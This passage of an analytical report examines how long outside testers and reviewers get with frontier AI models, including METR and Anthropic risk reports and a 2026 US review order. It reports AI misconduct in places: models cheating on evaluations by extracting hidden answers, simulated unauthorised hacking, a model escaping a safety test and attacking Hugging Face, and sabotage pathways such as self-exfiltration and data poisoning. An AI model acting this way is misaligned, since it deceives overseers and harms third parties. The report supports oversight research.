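| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 15, 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Checkpoint from February 2024 |
| Later Gemini models | 2024 to 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI's Grok models | 2023 to 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's testers received a checkpoint from the month when the first users got Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of their "number of weeks" of testing probably came after that first release. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than five weeks after release, so some of its week of work may also have come after release.

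METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the table does not show a steady decline. Other testers had the short periods in 2026, and they may always have had less time. A closer comparison is AISI's time with Anthropic's models, which fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, the next release.

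Some testers said they now had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing.

Frequent releases do not fully explain the shortest testing windows. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after the first preview of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, yet in both cases an outside tester had only about three days to test the new model. The developers may have finished these models late, or kept them for internal work before sharing them.

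AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that miclchen quotes, says that testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. METR got access to GPT-5 20 business days before release, although its work took three weeks. The red teamers for GPT-4o also had more than 20 days. The known testing windows for 2026 are all much shorter.

Part of each testing window also goes to reporting the results and responding to them. METR sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, six days before its release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before its release. If METR had found a serious problem in either model, OpenAI would have had less than a week to fix it and retest the model, unless it delayed the launch.

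METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists the organisation's model reports with their dates. The GPT-4o report appeared 86 days after the model's launch. From GPT-4.5 onwards, METR's reports on OpenAI's models appeared on release day, so it had to finish its testing, analysis and writing before release. The list includes reports on only two (GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5) of the 17 OpenAI and Anthropic releases of 2026 counted earlier. METR says xAI has given it access, but the list has no reports on xAI or Google models.

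### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times reported on April 11, 2025, five days before the release of o3, that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

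The sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also criticised what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to training models further on specialist data to see whether someone could misuse them, for example to develop a biological weapon. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints instead of the version released to the public.

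OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains some of the drop in testing time, because a developer can run thousands of automated exercises at once. It helps less with designing new tests or with studies of human participants.

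Comparing six months with a few days overstates the change, because the first figure seems closer to the time spent on all safety work and the second to the time one tester had access. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but its system card does not give the length of each expert's access. METR tested o3 for 15 days according to OpenAI and for three weeks according to METR.

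METR still considered that short. It had tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that testers could get higher performance from the model with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. This public statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous quotations because METR is describing its own work. It supports the claim that testing was too short, but doesn't show that every tester had lost nearly six months.

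### What a few days rule out

Testers try to draw out a model's full ability through rounds of prompting and adjustment. Each round depends on the results of the one before, so more staff or computers can speed up the work only so far. If a round takes two working days, testers can complete one in a three-day window and seven in three weeks (15 working days).

Testers who run out of time may be unable to rule out abilities they have not seen. METR had six days with o1-preview and found no abilities beyond those of the best public models it had already tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. A safety case based on inability needs such an upper bound. In its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) also describes its test results as a lower bound on the model's potential abilities.

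Rare behaviour also takes many attempts to find. MindStudio reports that in one set of simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. If each run has a chance p of showing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.004, a tester limited to 100 runs would have a 33% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Raising that to 95% would take about 750 runs. Fast, unrestricted access could make up for a short testing window here, but testers who share a slow connection don't have that access.

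The same exercises show why testers need the final version. In an earlier configuration, Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. Someone who tested only that configuration would have reported a rate 30 times that of the later one. A late change can also make a model more dangerous, just as Boeing's redesign of MCAS made the 737 MAX more dangerous. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran a final set of automated tests on the version it launched, but METR had only an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI (2025) reports in its o3 system card that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates, but METR tested earlier checkpoints.

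Short testing periods also leave little time to develop new experiments. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, ten days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Declining was probably more useful than a hurried report that found nothing wrong, but Anthropic released the model without the assessment. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged giving outside testers "fairly short notice".

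Better tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost up to $1 million. An evaluator would have to start buying the flaws long before it received the model.

Studies with human participants also need preparation. OpenAI could use human evaluators during its one week with GPT-4o because it had booked them in advance. But early recruitment does not shorten the study. Researchers who want to know whether a model helps beginners over several weeks of laboratory work need the model for several weeks. They could use an earlier checkpoint, provided they then showed that the final version was no more helpful.

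### Problems that longer windows would not solve

METR (2026) could not reliably measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had the final checkpoint. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, but the model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way.

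The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI that the model could not fully automate AI research. With more time, METR could perhaps have written tasks harder to cheat on. But it also wanted to know whether future models were becoming better behaved or just better at hiding misconduct. METR said a traditional pre-release test could not answer that question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

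Information from the developer can partly make up for a short testing period. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that both steps increased its confidence in the results. Evaluators still have to trust the developer's answers or find a way to check them.

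A model can also do harm before its final version exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a safety test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, so testing the protected product just before release probably would not have revealed the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees and work inside the company throughout development.

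In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI, studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. Four months is about 40 times as long as Apollo reportedly had with GPT-6 Astra, and longer than two typical OpenAI release intervals in 2026. By early December, though, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

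### Who controls access

Evaluators usually depend on developers for access to models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to both short testing periods and limited access. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

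A developer can also refuse access altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that September.

Even when outsiders test a model in time, the public may not see the results until later. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared 25 days after Astra's release. AISI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to see what the model would attempt without them. Astra tried unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's other evaluations of the model, so OpenAI knew of at least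 some of AISI's work by launch day.

Developers sometimes postpone or withdraw releases over security concerns. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra over concerns that hackers could use it to outpace human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It released the model about four weeks later. In late September, it also withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 after widespread security worries (Hale, 2026). If Apollo had only three days with Astra, the August delay added to total safety work but gave Apollo little time. A developer that postpones a launch still has to decide whether to give outside testers some of the extra time.

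### When a rival releases a comparable model

A developer that delays a model may see a competitor release a similar one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI addressed this in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the policy on catastrophic risks that it first applied to o3 in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

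Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2024. If another company reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The case for these clauses is that one company's caution achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. A careful developer might also lose customers and influence to a careless one. But a second poorly protected model gives attackers another system to try and might help with tasks the first could not. If several companies had such clauses, each could cite another's lower standards as a reason to relax its own.

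The clauses concern safeguards and do not directly permit shorter tests. Using OpenAI's clause properly would require extra work, because its staff would have to assess a rival's model that they could not study before its release. That could take weeks, during which the pressure to launch would be strongest. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. Common rules would weaken the argument for relaxing safeguards to match a rival, at least among the companies covered.

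## Anthropic's risk reports: how long a written case for a frontier model takes

After testing its models, a developer still has to turn the results into a written argument about how much risk the models pose. Anthropic has published such arguments since October 2025, first as sabotage risk reports and later as risk reports. A risk report can cover several models and does not have to accompany a release.

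Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest published equivalents of a safety case for a frontier model already in use. Each one divides a broad claim about risk into narrower claims and gives evidence for them, and METR has reviewed at least part of every report. Bowman (2025), who was lead author on the first report, calls it a safety case in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

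Anthropic's risk reports fall short of a full safety case mainly because of when they are published and who makes the decision. Anthropic published each of the four reports after releasing at least one of the main models it covers. Anthropic also writes the case and makes the decision itself, whereas a reactor designer or platform operator needs a regulator's acceptance. The first report was a trial run, which Anthropic (2025) described as "not currently load-bearing" because its policy did not yet require one.

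### Four reports in ten months

| Report | Main models covered | Release of those models | Publication | Pages | Days from release to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | May 22 and August 5, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 60 | 159 and 84 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 10 or 11, 2026 | 53 | 5 or 6 |
| February risk report | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | February 5, 2026 (Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | Over 100 | At most 23 |
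| August risk report | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | June 9, 2026 (Mythos 5) | August 14, 2026 | 186 | 66 |

Anthropic dates the Opus 4.6 report to February 10, while METR dates it to February 11. SOFX reports the length of that report, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the length of the August report.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's policy might impose later. The pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman. The team had no earlier report to copy. Anthropic set August 20 as the cutoff for evidence and published the report 69 days later.

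When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Seventy-eight days later, it published the next report, on Opus 4.6. If work on that report began with the promise, build time had fallen from six months to about 11 weeks.

Anthropic wrote its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) at shorter notice and published it in April 2026, on the same day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, it corrected the update to clarify that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors training, not the whole system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, also needed corrections. It had attributed a quotation from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The misattributed quotation hardly matters, but the error in the update made a safeguard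 look better tested than it was. An outside reviewer who saw the update before launch might have caught that error.

### What carried over from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

The pilot and the Opus 4.6 report both cover sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model is one whose goals or behaviour conflict with its developer's intentions. The table compares the two arguments as METR summarised them.

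| Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | What Anthropic had to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Nine pathways to catastrophe | Eight of the nine, in the same order | The risk estimate for each pathway |
| Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Opus 4.6 has limits in hidden reasoning and long-term planning that make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring | The claim itself and the ability tests |
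| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests | Tests of concealment |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce such goals, and its tests found no evidence of them | The tests of Opus 4.6 (the claim about training could also serve for later models) |

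The pathways include planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models and copying the model to outside computers. They describe what could go wrong at an AI company, so they change little from one model to the next. Anthropic dropped only one pathway, leaks that sabotage the developer.

The claims changed more because Opus 4.6 was more capable. Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on the model failing at long tasks, so it put more weight on the model's goals and on monitoring. Evidence about goals is harder to check because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

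Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and ability that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. If true, this would let a developer reuse much of its case for the next model. METR, which had seen private information about the changes in training, thought the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong reassurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for experiments showing that similar changes had left behaviour largely the same in the past. Collecting that evidence would take time, so reusing the case would save less time.

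Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reused much of this outline. For the first two claims, its headings are almost the same as those in the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and appear in the same order. The argument changed again for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight main claims, though its list of eight pathways was still essentially the same.

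The August argument sorts misalignment into three types: known problems, unknown ones that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown ones that appear only in certain contexts. For each type, Anthropic considers the probability p that it exists, the harm h it would cause, and the fraction u of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

Risk = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

In practice, the terms depend on one another, so a developer that improved its monitoring may have to revise more than the u terms. Anthropic's first claim is that its models lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning or acting without leaving signs a monitor could detect. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. It would therefore have to review much of the case again if a new model were better at concealment.

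In a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that the formula is correct but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He is also sceptical that monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and it later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after these and similar incidents.

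### How long METR's reviews took

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report has the clearest timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| February 11 | Anthropic shares an unredacted draft report | 0 |
| February 25 | METR sends Anthropic a draft review | 14 |
| March 3 | Anthropic sends a revised report | 20 |
| March 4 | METR submits its original and updated reviews for clearance | 21 |
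| March 12 | METR publishes its findings | 29 |

The review took three weeks, and clearance added eight days. The total of 29 days equals the average interval between Anthropic's releases in 2026, so a team doing one such review at a time would barely keep up.

According to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's team also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had to approve METR's review before publication. METR reworded one minor point about training so that it revealed less, and said the change did not affect its major conclusions.

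METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major objections. One was that Anthropic had not properly examined how evaluation awareness affected its alignment tests. METR had also found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 in its own tests, compared with five by Opus 4.5, although it had not tested the two models in exactly the same way.

The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after follow-up questions, so the final count was zero. METR worried that the five might have felt pressure to change their answers.

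After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Most of these concerned unclear explanations, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting. The objections about evaluation awareness and the limits of the model's abilities remained, because answering them would have required new experiments. METR also recommended monitoring close to 100% of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10%.

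The pilot followed a similar pattern. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. METR had seen internal test data and interviewed key employees. Its main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason in misaligned ways without showing it in its written reasoning.

METR (2026) said it would have been less sure about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence and might have needed longer to reach the same conclusion.

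Later reviews took longer to appear, even though each covered only one section of a report.

| Review | Published | Days after the report | METR's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | October 28, 2025 | 0 | Unredacted report, internal data and interviews |
| Opus 4.6 report | March 12, 2026 | 29 or 30 | Unredacted report and answers to questions |
| February report, automated research | May 8, 2026 | At least 69 | Included evidence from the Opus 4.6 review |
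| August report, misalignment | October 20, 2026 | 67 | Internal report only |
| August report, automated research | November 5, 2026 | 83 | Private report and extensive internal data |

These are elapsed times, and METR may have worked on a review for only some of those days. For the pilot, METR worked from drafts, so the report and review could come out together. For February, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated version, and drew partly on material from its previous review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their October work "relatively lightweight", yet the review appeared more than two months after the report.

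The most important disagreement was in the November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By the time METR published this view, 113 days had passed and Anthropic had put out four more main releases. An early warning is much less useful if outside confirmation takes that long.

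### Access and independence

Anthropic gave METR more access in the autumn, following a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to that of employees and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would show outsiders the evidence and let them report their conclusions.

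The public still has to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. In the Opus 4.6 review, by contrast, the redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

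Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the research threshold in November, which suggests some independence of judgement, but it could not make the company act on its view.

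### From a threshold to a schedule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, close to a safety case, identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how it had reduced them.

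In early 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote the Opus 4.6 report anyway. Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect and introduced regular risk reports.

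According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "ambitious but achievable" and does not treat as hard commitments.

A fixed schedule has two advantages. Anthropic has to write a report even if it decides that a model falls just below a threshold, and reports can cover models that the company uses but never releases. For example, the August report covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use, so a rule requiring safety cases only at release would not have applied to it.

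Anthropic had also learned that fixed deadlines could hurt quality. Its first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late so that staff could draw out more of the model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushing them.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects to later changes in the thresholds, because a developer in a hurry can usually find a reason why a threshold should not count. He thinks a developer should give up something significant before changing one. He still praises the August report for revealing problems that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

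The schedule also means that Anthropic releases models without waiting for a report that covers them. The August report covered the period to July 15 and appeared 30 days later. Opus 5 came out between those dates, on July 24. Suppose coverage dates are G days apart and each report appears L days after its coverage date. For a model released at a random time, the first report that covers it appears G/2 + L days later on average. With L = 30, as for the August report, that average is 75 days if coverage dates are 90 days apart and 120 days if they are 180 days apart. At its average pace in 2026, Anthropic would make about four more releases in 120 days.

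Updates between reports can shorten the wait for a particular model, and Anthropic refined its rules for these updates in May. System cards can also apply a report's conclusions to newer models, though this depends on those conclusions being right. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applied the August risk rating in this way.

In August, Anthropic downgraded one of the verdicts in its February risk report. Anthropic has filters that block help with biological weapons, but it did not run them on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report came out during that gap. METR's review of the report dealt with automated research and would not have covered the filters. Regular reporting gave Anthropic an occasion to correct the verdict, but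 by then it had stood for almost six months.

In April the company had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review of the August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was in force at the time, still had a section on the timing of external review and reviewers' access.

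### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws. According to *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic gave it to more than 50 partner organisations in Project Glasswing, which used it to find and patch weaknesses in critical software before attackers could exploit them.

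On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations. It offered Fable 5 for general use with additional safeguards and kept Mythos 5 separate (Anthropic, 2026). The public therefore waited 63 days after the preview for a model of this class, and longer counting from when Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview.

Anthropic delayed Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time to repair software. Writing the risk report did not cause the delay, since Anthropic published its update on the model on the first day. Hacking is not one of the core threats in Anthropic's risk reports, an omission Mowshowitz criticised. A developer can therefore have good reason to delay a model because of a danger that its written case barely covers.

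A limited release like this could also give reviewers time. The 63 days were long enough for two consecutive reviews the length of METR's review of Opus 4.6. Reviewers could also have used evidence from the partners' work with the model, although 50 organisations looking for software flaws would reveal less about ordinary use than weeks of public access would.

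## Government review windows: the US order of June 2026 and the EU code of practice

Anthropic decided for itself how long to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, but governments have also begun asking for access to new models or documents about them. A US order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days. The EU's code of practice calls for a report by the day a model goes on the market, and California requires developers to publish one by the day of release. None of the three requires developers to wait for a regulator's acceptance, which offshore and railway companies must do.

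### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Its testing provisions cover only hacking. The process, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has three steps:

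1. While a model is in development, the developer can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of tests of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
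3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no interval between the two releases, so government staff could continue testing while the partners used the model, or the developer could release it to the public the next day.

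Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The order does not call for a safety case or any other written argument, set an acceptable level of risk, or specify what should happen if the testers find a problem. It states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, so a developer can release a model even if the testers have not finished.

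The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. This would add time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The paper also recommends that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

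### From 90 days to 30

A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* instead describes the 90 days as mandatory testing. The White House scrapped the draft that month. Officials then argued for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

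Supporters of early access could point to the government's poor preparation for Mythos Preview. Weeks after the model's release, the agency that helps protect the country's critical infrastructure still did not have it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Security officials also worried about what spies, criminals and rogue insiders might do with such models.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undermine a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). American developers also compete with Chinese models that anyone can download, and they would lose sales if a review window held back only American models.

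These arguments are mostly about whether to hold models back at all, but the length of the window determines how much testing is possible. The table again assumes that a round of prompting and adjustment takes two working days. The last column assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic submit every main release for the full period, at their combined pace of 14 releases between January 1 and September 3, 2026.

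| Maximum window | Working days | Rounds of testing | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 20 to 22 | 10 or 11 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 64 or 65 | 32 | 5.1 |

The order covers only models above a threshold for hacking ability, so the actual workload would be lower, though other developers would add to it.

The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, but the figure fits the earlier evidence fairly well. It is just long enough for the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard suggests, and it would have covered METR's 21-day review of the Opus 4.6 report. Fourteen days would have been too short for either, while 90 would have left time for studies with human participants, or for defenders to repair software before more people got the model.

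The government could start reviewing an earlier checkpoint while the developer finished its own work, so a 30-day window might delay a release by less than 30 days.

### GPT-5.6 arrives before the framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, but OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready after 24 days. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the first release to government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

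OpenAI started with 20 partners on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and people defending computer systems. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the quickest route to a wide release.

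CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran additional tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public got the model on July 9, 13 days after the partners did. This preview was about as long as the window some in industry had wanted, and less than half as long as the window in the order.

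The order would have put government testing before the partners' access, whereas much of the testing of GPT-5.6 took place during that access. But officials had already seen a preview of the model's abilities, so they probably had more than 13 days to form a view. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials and said that OpenAI had made many changes. If so, access gave the officials some influence, even without a formal power to reject the model.

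OpenAI said it had received government approval. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The official was formally right, because the government could not have stopped GPT-5.6 under the new order. But it had other laws to use. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department, worried about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had used export controls to ban foreigners from using them, and Anthropic had to disable both models for a time. Having just seen this, a company in OpenAI's position would have found a voluntary request hard to refuse.

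Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the export controls and in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. It seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before they went offline, but presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the outcome. A longer testing window might therefore not have changed the decision.

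### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with selected companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires the tests of hacking ability to be classified but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework itself. The framework was still unpublished as of September 10, CBS News reported.

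Axios expected the framework to set the rules for the 30-day window, including how the government would protect a developer's secrets. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether testers have a deadline, what they give the developer at the end, or whether a revised model starts a new window. The offshore and railway rules cover such points and are public.

Secrecy also affects competition. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would learn the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers objected and that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A developer that does not know the rules cannot schedule a release around them. It is reasonable to keep the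 hacking tests secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them, but it is harder to see why the timetable should be secret.

### Which government tests first

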